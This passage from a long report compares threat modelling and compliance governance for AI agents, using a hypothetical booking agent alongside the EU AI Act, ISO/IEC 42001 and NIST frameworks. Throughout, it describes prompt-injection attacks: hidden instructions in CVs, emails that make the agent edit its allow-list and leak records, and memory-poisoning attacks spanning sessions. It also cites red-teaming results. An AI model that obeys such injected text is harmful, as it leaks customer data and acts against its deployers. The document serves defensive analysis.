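So 50 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of nearly 6 percent, and that figure applies only to attacks like the ones the developer tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can't prove a defence is robust, because a tester can only try hard to break it and fail. They suggest that developers spend some time attacking their own defences by hand, since people in their competition succeeded in every one of a subset of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

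### When to revise the threat model

Test results apply only to the version of the system that the team tested. For the booking platform, these events should prompt new tests and a revision of the threat model:

- **The agent gains a tool, a permission or a new source of text.** The developer redraws the diagram and looks for new paths. Connecting the agent to a calendar, for example, would add another way for data to leave.
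- **The model changes.** The developer repeats the injection tests and the ordinary requests, since resistance varies so much between models.
- **A plugin or MCP server updates.** Baek and colleagues argue that a component should not stay trusted just because it was harmless when somebody installed it.
- **Researchers publish a new kind of attack.** The developer finds the part of each attack tree where it belongs and scores those outcomes again.
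- **Something goes wrong, or nearly does.** The developer asks whether the threat model included the event, and if so, why the mitigation failed.

Risk can also rise when nothing in the system has changed. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario when the attacker was the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87 percent of scenarios when the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. Developers therefore have a reason to repeat the tests when a more capable model is released, even if they don't plan to use it.

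### What researchers have tested

Published tests can save a team some work, but they cover some threats much better than others. Of the 22 attack studies with reusable material in Baek and colleagues' survey, sixteen used a single agent and six used several. Most of their coverage was of prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory and attacks through tools. Few covered attacks that persist across sessions, the people who supervise agents, or shared infrastructure. Only seven tested a defence, and that count doesn't show whether the attackers adapted to it.

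The survey also covers 11 benchmarks, ten of which test single agents. Two exceptions to the general pattern are AgentLAB, which has 644 attacks that unfold over long interactions, and TAMAS, which has 300 attacks on groups of agents. The survey's figures don't describe the whole field, because Baek and colleagues left out studies with no public material. The benchmarks also overlap heavily with the 22 studies, so they aren't independent evidence of the gaps.

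For the booking platform, the weak coverage of long-running attacks is the most serious gap. AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't detect an attack that starts on Monday and does its damage on Friday. Girrens and Wang built a version that keeps the agent's memory across several requests, but they say researchers still need attacks designed for persistent memory. The developer would therefore learn little about the failed-payments attack from a good score on a standard benchmark, and would have to write the two-session test in the table above themselves.

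## What compliance governance asks for and produces

The booking platform's developer can keep the threat model and its test results private. Compliance governance involves outsiders, such as a business customer, an auditor or a regulator, who want evidence that an organisation handles its AI risks properly.

Companies often mention three sets of requirements together: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's AI Act, which is the only one of the three that is law.

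| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary guidance | A standard with an optional certificate | Binding law |
| Who has to act | Any organisation that chooses to | An organisation that wants the certificate | Providers and deployers, depending on what the AI does |
| Who checks | Nobody, unless a customer asks | The organisation's own auditors, then a certification body | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body, and later the authorities |
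| What follows from failure | Nothing from NIST | The organisation doesn't get the certificate, or loses it | Orders to fix or withdraw the system, and fines |

Under the AI Act, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work.

### NIST's framework and its work on agents

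NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023. It lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should aim for, grouped under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, roles and an inventory of AI systems. At the booking platform, this would settle who may give the agent a new permission and who responds when it goes wrong.
- Map covers the setting: what the agent is for, whom it could affect, and which parts come from other companies.
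- Measure covers testing and monitoring, including tests of security.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, choosing a response to each, and planning for incidents and for switching the system off.

An organisation that works through all four ends up with written policies, an inventory, a description of each system's purpose and context, test results, and a record of risks with the chosen responses and the residual risk. It can also write a profile, which compares its current practice with where it wants to be.

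NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow its framework carefully, and one might let its agent cancel bookings without approval while the other forbids it.

The AI RMF predates the spread of agents, and NIST has since begun work specifically on them. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, covers voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents prove their identity and how to evaluate their security. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and by 2 April on a paper about identity and authorisation, which are directly relevant to the confused deputy problem.

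Two other projects build on NIST's older security guidance. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The control overlays adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. A concept paper from August 2025 proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The overlays should be more specific than the AI RMF. US federal agencies may also give them more weight, since they have to use the underlying catalogue.

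### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Despite the name, this isn't software. It is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. An organisation builds one roughly like this:

1. It decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its leaders adopt a policy and assign responsibilities.
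2. It carries out a risk assessment, using its own criteria for what is acceptable. It also assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.
3. It chooses a response to each risk and compares its choices with the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, in case it has overlooked one.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out each one.
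5. It carries out internal audits to check that people do what the documents describe. Managers review the results and correct any problems.

A few lines from the booking platform's statement of applicability might read like this:

| Control | Included? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Yes | The developer has to find out which message led to which action. |
| Suppliers | Yes | The agent depends on Anthropic, OpenClaw and the author of the email plugin. |
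| Preparing data to build AI | No | The developer doesn't train a model. |

The standard requires internal auditors to be impartial, so a solo developer would have to bring in somebody else.

An organisation can stop there or apply for a certificate. ISO writes the standards, and separate certification bodies issue the certificates. Their auditors review the organisation's documents, then visit to check whether it follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

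Suppose the booking platform grows into a company with thirty employees and earns the certificate. The auditors have confirmed that the company assessed the risk of the agent leaking customer records, that a named manager accepted the residual risk, and that staff review the decision regularly. This is useful evidence that a company with no management system couldn't provide. But the agent could still have full access to the production database and permission to email anybody. None of the 38 controls specifies how much access an agent may have, and the auditors don't have to test the agent by attacking it. They examine a sample of records from the part of the company that the certificate covers.

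A related document, ISO/IEC 27090, does deal with prompt injection and with attackers who gain extra privileges through a chain of tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is only guidance. It contains no requirement that an auditor could test, so a company can't use it to prove anything to a regulator.

The certificate doesn't establish conformity with the AI Act either. Under the Act's presumption of conformity, if a provider follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have that status. Nannini and colleagues argue that the standard couldn't easily acquire it, because it manages risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people outside the organisation. This contrast is too sharp, since the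 standard also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. But each organisation decides what to do about those effects by its own criteria. The standard's coverage is also incomplete, as the European standards committee says in a passage Nannini and colleagues quote: "ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all quality management requirements of the AI Act".

### Which agents the AI Act covers

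The AI Act doesn't define "AI agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to agents, but it calls its views on the subject "only preliminary".

The Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, and requires disclosure that some others are AI. It imposes no duties on most systems. An estimate from when the Commission was preparing the law put their share at 85 percent, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

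An agent's risk category depends on what people use it for, not on how it works. Nannini and colleagues compare nine kinds of agent, most of which are language models that call tools. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. One that answers customers' questions usually isn't, unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

The booking agent therefore isn't high-risk, even though it holds the password to a production database. If the platform has customers in the EU, the main rules that apply are data protection law, because the agent handles personal data, and Article 50 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. People must be told at the start of the first interaction, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide from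 an industry foundation. The booking agent answers customers in the developer's name, so a customer could easily think a person had written the reply. The developer assembled the agent from OpenClaw, a Claude model and a plugin, and so probably counts as its provider and has to add a notice.

Suppose the developer wants to hire an assistant and asks the same agent to rank the applicants' CVs. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. By changing the agent's purpose in this way, the developer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties that follow, even though the agent's permissions and weaknesses haven't changed.

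Borderline cases are harder to classify. In May, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes practical examples.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The timetable is now:

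| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
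| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. In its view, applying the duties on the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

A system already in use by the relevant date doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The developer's recruitment agent would be exempt on this basis if it was in use before December 2027. The exemption might not last long, since agents change often, but the regulation leaves open whether a new model or plugin is a significant change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, even if the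 design doesn't change.

### The high-risk duties

Four of the duties overlap with a threat modeller's work. The European Commission publishes the Act's text as amended in July. The recruitment agent illustrates what each duty would involve.

*Article 9* requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. For the recruitment agent, one risk is that it ranks some groups of applicants unfairly, and another is that a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, as in the earlier example. The provider has to remove or reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and the residual risk has to be acceptable. The article sets no figure for acceptable risk, so the provider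 is the first to judge what is acceptable.

The provider also has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting it into use. For instance, the developer could decide in advance that a hidden instruction may change the ranking in no more than 2 of 200 trials. Setting the limit first makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

*Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and make it as resilient as possible to errors. The system also has to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A CV with a hidden instruction fits one of the attacks the article lists, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though the term "prompt injection" doesn't appear. Nannini and colleagues conclude that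 an instruction such as "do not delete files" can't satisfy this duty, because the model may not follow it. In their reading, the provider has to withhold the ability itself, for example by giving an agent that summarises email a read-only connection.

The meaning of an "appropriate" level of security is still vague. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, suggests yes-or-no evidence, such as whether the organisation has completed and recorded its robustness tests. An auditor can check this quickly, but the law requires the system itself to be robust, and a company could truthfully answer "yes" even if its system did badly in the tests.

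Under *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. According to a guide to the rules by Flux Point Studios, a software company, providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months could be too short for an agent with long-term memory. If an applicant's email planted a false rule that took effect eight months later, the log might show the bad ranking but no longer the source of the rule.

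*Article 14* deals with human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How far these measures go depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

An agent can act faster than its overseer can respond. If the recruitment agent emails a rejection to every applicant, pressing a stop button a minute later achieves little. Nannini and colleagues argue that when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, a person must be able to step in before it happens. They also cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

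To show that it meets these and the Act's other duties, the provider of a high-risk system produces:

- technical documentation, which describes the design, the risk management and the tests
- instructions for use
- automatic logs
- written procedures for its quality management system
- a plan for monitoring the system once it is in use, and reports of serious incidents
- a declaration of conformity, in which the provider formally takes responsibility
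- an entry in a public EU database, for most uses in Annex III

In July, the EU extended the Act's allowances for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized companies could already simplify their technical documentation, and somewhat larger ones now can too. Many small and medium-sized companies can now also use a simpler quality management system, which only the very smallest companies could use before.

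### Who checks

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it has to pass a conformity assessment. For recruitment systems, the provider carries this out itself, without an outside inspector. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to do these assessments. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which for a medical device often requires an outside assessor.

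Notified bodies have to specify which technologies they are competent to assess. The EU's new list of codes for this purpose includes agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies", a category for anything the other codes don't cover.

Standards should make these assessments more consistent. The first one written for the AI Act is EN 18286. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the EU cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, so it now brings the presumption of conformity that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Like ISO/IEC 42001, though, it concerns how an organisation works. The planned standards on risk management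 and cybersecurity deal more directly with an agent's weaknesses. They were still working drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, and the standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of the year.

An agent may also change after its assessment. A substantial modification, which is a change the provider hadn't planned for that affects the system's compliance or purpose, requires a new assessment. An agent with long-term memory can drift without anybody editing its code, as the booking agent would if it saved a customer's false rule. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

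Once a system is in use, national authorities can investigate it. They would supervise the booking developer, whose agent combines one company's model with other people's software. If the same company makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises it alone. The Office can enter business premises, examine records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system. It publishes its decisions. A company that defies an order can face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

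The Commission also supervises general-purpose models, such as the Claude model behind the booking agent. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the developer some assurance about the model but none about the agent, because the developer decides which passwords the agent can reach.

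National authorities can impose fines of the same size for breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, but the lower of the two limits applies to a small company. A solo developer with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €6,000. An order to take the agent out of use could cost the developer more.

### The case for compliance

A threat modeller can decide to accept a risk, sometimes without giving the people it would harm any say. If the booking developer accepts a small chance that the agent leaks customer records, the developer saves the cost of a mitigation and the customers bear most of the harm. They can't inspect the agent, and they may not know it exists. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list wasn't a customer of the agent's user at all. The best argument for compliance is that it gives these people some protection that doesn't depend on the goodwill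 of whoever runs the agent. Anybody who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to an authority, which can demand documents that no customer would see.

A legal minimum also protects careful companies. Safeguards cost money and make an agent less convenient, so a company that adds them may lose business to one that doesn't. Few developers volunteer information about their safety practices. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents and found that fewer than 20 percent of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10 percent reported safety evaluations by outsiders. Some of the others may have good policies they haven't published, but customers can't tell which.

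Compliance also settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. When the booking agent leaks a record, Anthropic, OpenClaw's authors, the plugin's author and the developer could all blame one another. The AI Act gives the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer separate duties. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help they will give its provider. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, so the developer of the recruitment agent couldn't shift responsibility to the volunteer who wrote the email plugin. That is demanding for a solo developer.

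Shared requirements also make companies easier to compare. A hotel choosing between two booking platforms would learn little from their threat models. The two teams may have used different categories and scales, and neither would want to publish a list of its weaknesses. A certificate or a declaration of conformity reveals much less, but both companies have had to answer the same questions. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into verifiable processes. The consumer organisation ANEC helped to write the standard and pressed for clear requirements on accountability, which gave consumers a say they wouldn't have in one company's threat model.

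This case is strongest where the duties are heavy and an authority enforces them. For the booking agent as it stands, the AI Act requires little more than a notice that customers are dealing with AI. Even for the recruitment agent, the provider would assess its own work, and nobody could enforce the high-risk duties before December 2027.

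## How threat modelling and compliance governance differ

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider has to identify risks, choose measures against them and test the result. A threat modeller does much the same, so the two kinds of work can look alike on paper. They differ in these ways:

| | Threat modelling | Compliance governance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find a system's weaknesses and fix them | To meet obligations and show that the organisation meets them |
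| Question asked | What can go wrong here, and what will we do about it? | What do we have to do, and can we prove that we do it? |
| Unit examined | One deployed system, with its data flows and permissions | The organisation's processes, or an AI system's purpose and the company's legal role |
| Audience | The people who build and run the system | Managers, customers, auditors and regulators |
| Trigger for revision | A new tool, permission or model, a new kind of attack, or an incident | A scheduled audit, a new law, a new purpose or a substantial modification |
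| Output | Attack paths, ranked risks, design changes and tests | An inventory, named owners, policies, risk records and evidence |
| What counts as failure | Harm can happen by a route the team missed or thought it had blocked | The organisation doesn't meet a requirement, or can't show that it does |

### The differences that matter most

Threat modelling and compliance governance differ most, in practice, in the unit they examine. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management system, while the AI Act applies to AI systems, according to their intended purpose, and to the companies that provide or use them. According to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), governance frameworks describe what an organisation should document but provide no common way to represent an agent's complete structure.

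Suppose the booking developer replaces the agent's read-only database account with one that has full access. The agent keeps its name, owner and purpose, so its inventory entry is still correct. But the threat model changes, because there is now a path to corrupting the bookings. The technical documentation for a high-risk system should cover a change like this, but the booking agent isn't high-risk.

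The two activities can also fail independently. A team can follow every step of a threat modelling method and still miss the route an attacker takes, and a company can break a rule without being attacked. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give the example of a consumer lender that can't reconstruct the reasons for a decision, which puts it in breach even if its systems are secure.

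Threat modelling and compliance governance both face the difficult question of whether to judge people by their process or by the result. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *CISA Feedback*, a response to the US government's cyber security agency, asks whether a reasonable investment is enough "even if mistakes creep in". It also warns that demands for transparency should not deter companies from threat modelling. A threat model lists weaknesses that haven't been fixed, so a developer who had to show it to outsiders would have a reason to keep it vague.

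The timing of reviews matters more for agents than for most software. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for assuming that an agent's constraints stay as they were at deployment. This criticism doesn't fully apply to the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. But many reviews happen on a fixed schedule. AWS's *AI lifecycle risk management*, an article on ISO/IEC 42001, recommends threat modelling at least once a year and before any new AI function goes live.

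The failed-payments attack took only from Monday to Friday. An annual review would come too late, and so would a threat modeller who re-examined the system only when it got a new tool or model.

### The booking agent seen both ways

Suppose the booking platform has become a company with thirty employees, and an engineer and a compliance officer both examine the agent. The engineer traces the paths from emails, web pages and Telegram to the database and back out. They rank theft and disruption above the faulty cancellation, and propose a sandbox, an email allow-list, output checks and query limits. The compliance officer's file might look like this:

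| Record | Entry for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Customer-support agent built from OpenClaw, a Claude model and an email plugin. Handles personal data. Not high-risk under the AI Act. |
| Owner | The head of customer support |
| Policy | Only the owner may approve a new permission, and a person confirms every refund. |
| Risk record | Customer records could leak. The owner accepted the residual risk in June and will review it in December. |
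| Evidence | Refund approvals, a dated check of the allow-list, and the notice telling customers that they are dealing with AI |

The engineer benefits from this file too. Without a named owner, it may be unclear who can revoke one of the agent's permissions when the support team finds that permission convenient.

The engineer and the compliance officer will probably each find something the other misses. Van hamme and colleagues include a weakened security setting among the platform's harmful outcomes. By default, the agent runs commands on the same workstation as its own software. If the company keeps the allow-list in a file there, an email containing injected instructions could get the agent to add the attacker's address to the list and then send records to it. The compliance officer checks that the allow-list exists and is switched on, so it passes both before and after the attack. The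 engineer checks who can edit the list and moves it somewhere the agent can't write to.

The compliance officer is more likely to find an outdated policy. Guda and colleagues describe a real deployment in which agents checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. In about four in five cases, the agents cut the process from several days to less than one. But their document store still contained a superseded policy, so they asked customers for extra verification that was no longer required. An internal audit found this problem, along with logs of tool calls that nobody could match to the decisions those calls had influenced. Adversarial testing had revealed neither problem.

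Something similar could happen on the booking platform if the company made its refund terms more generous but the agent kept using the old file. The agent would refuse refunds that customers were due, even though nobody had attacked it and it had read the file correctly. A compliance officer who keeps a list of policies, with their owners and version numbers, could catch the problem by comparing the list with the agent's file. An engineer who only traced untrusted text would miss it, but one who used STPA might catch it, because STPA prompts the analyst to consider whether the agent has wrong information.

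Guda and colleagues describe a single deployment that they worked on themselves, so their account can't show how often audits find what attack tests miss. Both approaches could find one of the problems they describe, which is that the agents ran under accounts with far more access than their tasks required. Access reviews flagged these accounts because no job description justified the permissions, while a threat modeller would have flagged them because an attacker could use them.

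### A certified company with an exploitable agent

FSI-AgentGov's *ISO 42001 Mapping*, part of a collection of governance controls for agents, reports that Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 certification covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio as of May 2026. The auditors certified how Microsoft manages its AI, so EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that came to light in 2025, would not by itself show that they had made a mistake, even if Microsoft was already certified at the time.

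If a certified company learned of such a flaw and did nothing, it would have a failing management system as well as an exploitable agent, because correcting problems is part of the management system. An auditor can check for this by choosing a weakness from the threat model and tracing who heard about it, what they decided and whether anybody tested the fix.

### A well-defended agent that breaks the law

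Suppose the booking company starts letting customers pay later, and the agent decides who qualifies. The engineer has blocked every known path in the attack trees. In the US, a lender that rejects an applicant generally has to state its main reasons, and the rule quoted by Guda and colleagues says these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". If the company can't tell which factors led to the agent's decision, it may break this rule every time the agent rejects someone, however secure the agent is.

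No STRIDE category clearly covers this problem. An AI impact assessment would be more likely to reveal it, because the assessment considers whether the use is justified at all. For example, AWS suggests asking whether the system could cause "discrimination, exclusion, or loss of rights".

The engineer still needs to know about the law, because it changes the impact of an attack. If an applicant hides an instruction in a form and the agent changes its decision, the company may send a notice with the wrong reasons. Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated business must be able to find and correct the affected decisions afterwards, as well as prevent such attacks.

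### A risk register with no attack path

A risk register can use the vocabulary of threat modelling without being a threat model. An example table from AWS applies STRIDE to a generative AI system. Its row for tampering describes a malicious injection that alters the model's behaviour, assigns the threat to the design and development stage, lists the type of risk as "integrity", and names AWS products that can help. The row does not show where the injected text comes from, which tools the model can call or how data could leave.

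Other details suggest that AWS chose the categories before considering the system. The table places denial of service in the deployment stage, while a list later in the same article places it in operation and monitoring. For data disclosed when a system is retired, AWS suggests controls that include A.5.2, which concerns impact assessment. An assessment might reveal the leak but would not stop it. AWS offers its first table as an illustration, and it works as one, but a company could fill in a copy and wrongly believe it has analysed its agent.

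One way to tell the two documents apart is to change the design and see whether any entry changes. If the booking company removed the sandbox, the shell upload path would reopen in the attack tree, and the engineer would have to score it again. A register entry such as "prompt injection: likelihood moderate, impact high, owner: head of support" would stay the same. Another way is to check whether a tester could work from the entry. A tester given only "prompt injection" wouldn't know what to send or what to look for.

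### Threat modelling as the layer beneath governance

Specialists disagree about how the two activities fit together. AWS presents them as layers of one structure. The top layer is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets formal requirements. The middle layer contains general methods for managing risk, including the NIST AI RMF and ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any kind of organisation. The bottom layer contains techniques for analysing a particular system in detail, such as STRIDE, PASTA and LINDDUN.

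A policy that requires threat modelling gives it a secure place in an organisation, and can also provide the time, people and authority to act on the findings. Compliance can be a good reason to begin. In IBM's *Using Threat Modeling Manifesto to Get Going*, one of the Manifesto's authors sees nothing wrong with starting from "I need a threat model to keep my auditors happy", but adds that threat modelling can do much more.

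The picture's weakness is that it starts with requirements and works down to threats. An analyst who starts with a clause may look only for a threat that matches it. On the booking platform, useful discoveries about threats often have to inform the requirements. For example, the engineer finds that a hijacked agent could write the explanation an approver reads, so the company has to change its approval policy. Some duties, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI, also aren't based on any security analysis.

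AWS also writes that ISO/IEC 42001 "uses" STRIDE, but elsewhere in the article presents STRIDE as one of several methods an organisation could choose. The diagram is better read as advice on organising the work than as a description of what the standard requires.

### General guidance and particular systems

Van hamme and colleagues are less satisfied with the upper layers. In their view, resources such as OWASP's lists and NIST's profile for generative AI mainly describe the kinds of issue that exist. They identify three things that companies still lack a systematic way to do:

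- **Ground threats in a specific workflow.** "Sensitive information disclosure" has to become the theft of customer records by somebody who writes to the support inbox.
- **Trace a harmful outcome back to concrete attack routes.** For the stolen records, these run through attachments, web pages, outgoing emails and image links.
- **Choose mitigations according to the harm to the business.** The query limits deserve early attention because the website and the payment software depend on the same database.

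Guda and colleagues similarly complain that compliance guidance lists what a system must contain, such as access controls and audit logs, but that the list is not based on the ways an agent can be attacked or fail.

The age of the compliance frameworks explains part of the difference. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which sorts AI risks for auditors, finds that all the binding frameworks it covers were completed before or while agents came into wide use. It concludes that an audit of an agent against the AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be partial, and that auditors should add a source written for agents, such as OWASP's lists. According to Guda and colleagues, US bank regulators have for now explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk because these "are novel and rapidly evolving".

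But newer guidance won't close all three gaps. Van hamme and colleagues' criticism also applies to OWASP's recent lists for agents. The third gap is also smaller than it seems, because under both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, organisations are supposed to decide which risks matter most. They can choose their own method for doing this, and MATRA is one option.

Van hamme and colleagues still use general guidance. When they build an attack tree, they consult catalogues from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and others to choose the techniques, then look for the places in the system where each could work.

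### One set of findings for both

A third approach is to do the technical work once and use the results for both purposes. This requires a table that maps threats to the relevant requirements. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. Organisations can use it to find relevant controls and look for gaps in their coverage.

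Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describes an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Each file in it answers the same question: "which controls from framework X address vulnerability Y?" For the log-file attack, the booking company could use it like this:

1. The engineer labels the attack as agent goal hijack, ASI01 in OWASP's Top 10 for agents.
2. The compliance officer opens the files that map the agent risks to each framework. The AI Act file covers human oversight under Article 14 for every entry, and the ISO/IEC 42001 file covers impact assessment.
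3. The officer stores the attack path, the mitigation and the test results where both requirements can refer to them.

Dhiman proposes saving work in the same way on a larger scale. In a worked example, a bank that scores applicants for credit keeps one set of model documentation, evaluations, decision logs and impact assessments, and uses it for its certificate, its own risk management and the AI Act. This would plausibly save work, because security, legal and risk teams may otherwise each write their own description of the same system. Dhiman has not yet tested the scheme in an organisation, so how much work it would save is unknown.

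### What a mapping preserves and loses

The log-file attack shows what happens to a finding when somebody reduces it to a label and a list of controls:

| Part of the finding | After the mapping |
|---|---|
| A stranger's text redirects the agent | Kept, as a general label |
| Which requirements may be relevant | Added |
| The text arrives in a customer's log file | Lost |
| The agent can query every customer's records | Lost |
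| The records leave in an outgoing email | Lost |
| The allow-list stopped the email in a test | Kept only if somebody attaches the test results |
| Whether the requirement applies to this company | Left open |

The company has to settle the open question itself. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and the booking agent isn't one, so a link to Article 14 doesn't create a duty. Dhiman argues that mappings tend to flatten three differences of this kind:

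- Legal status: a company can satisfy the matching ISO/IEC 42001 control and still break the AI Act.
- The unit governed: a company-wide policy on human oversight doesn't prove that anybody can stop this particular agent.
- The idea of risk: the AI Act assigns a category by purpose, while the NIST framework has organisations measure risk in context.

An agent can be high-risk in one sense and not in the other. With its default settings, the booking agent has the highest possible MATRA score for theft of customer records, but it isn't high-risk in law. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk in law even if it does well in every test. Dhiman recommends recording both verdicts and never averaging them, so that a good test result can't hide a legal duty. Keeping the verdicts separate also stops the booking company from treating "not high-risk" as a security assessment.

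Working backwards from controls to attacks loses even more. The earlier version of the crosswalk includes a web page where users tick the frameworks they follow and see which risks they have covered. A company could tick ISO/IEC 42001 and get credit against prompt injection without testing its agent against a malicious email. Guilherme Junior acknowledges this and labels a score based only on ticks as unvalidated. The highest label, "Tool-Validated", requires evidence from testing tools or compliance reports for at least 20 of that version's 41 entries, so a company could earn it without testing the entry that covers its worst attack path.

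The links themselves are matters of judgement. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* discusses using language models to map the Alliance's own AI controls to NIST's, and notes that no authoritative answer exists to check them against. Teams often measure how many links match a reference set, but this can mislead when most controls belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

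κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If 60 percent of the controls belong to one category, a program that always chooses that category is right 60 percent of the time. Chance agreement is also 60 percent, so κ is 0. If chance agreement is 75 percent, an accuracy of 85 percent gives a κ of only 0.4. Even a high κ shows only that the program agrees with whoever made the reference set.

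Some publishers of mappings try to limit the damage. HITRUST's *What about ISO 42001?*, which maps the requirements of a security certification to the standard, warns that they "support but may not fully cover" it because the two documents have different purposes. FSI-AgentGov marks some of its links as partial and others as the organisation's responsibility, such as writing its own policy. OWASP's *Security Policy* for the crosswalk treats it as a security issue if a file wrongly states that a control satisfies an article of the AI Act. The maintainers promise to correct the error or publish a notice within 30 days of confirming it.

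The booking company can avoid the worst losses by keeping the attack path in the same record as the control. Dhiman already links each control to the requirement it serves and to the evidence for it. The company could also link the control to the attack it is supposed to stop, which runs from a log file through a database query to an outgoing email. When the engineer later adds a calendar tool, through which the records could also leak, the compliance officer can see which evidence no longer supports the claim recorded with it.

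## Rules that require threat modelling, and whether compliance improves security

Some rules and official guidance call for a threat model, so it can itself be a compliance document. Three examples, which differ greatly in legal force, are a voluntary European standard for AI security, advice on agents from six national cyber agencies, and a US law on medical devices.

### A European standard for AI security

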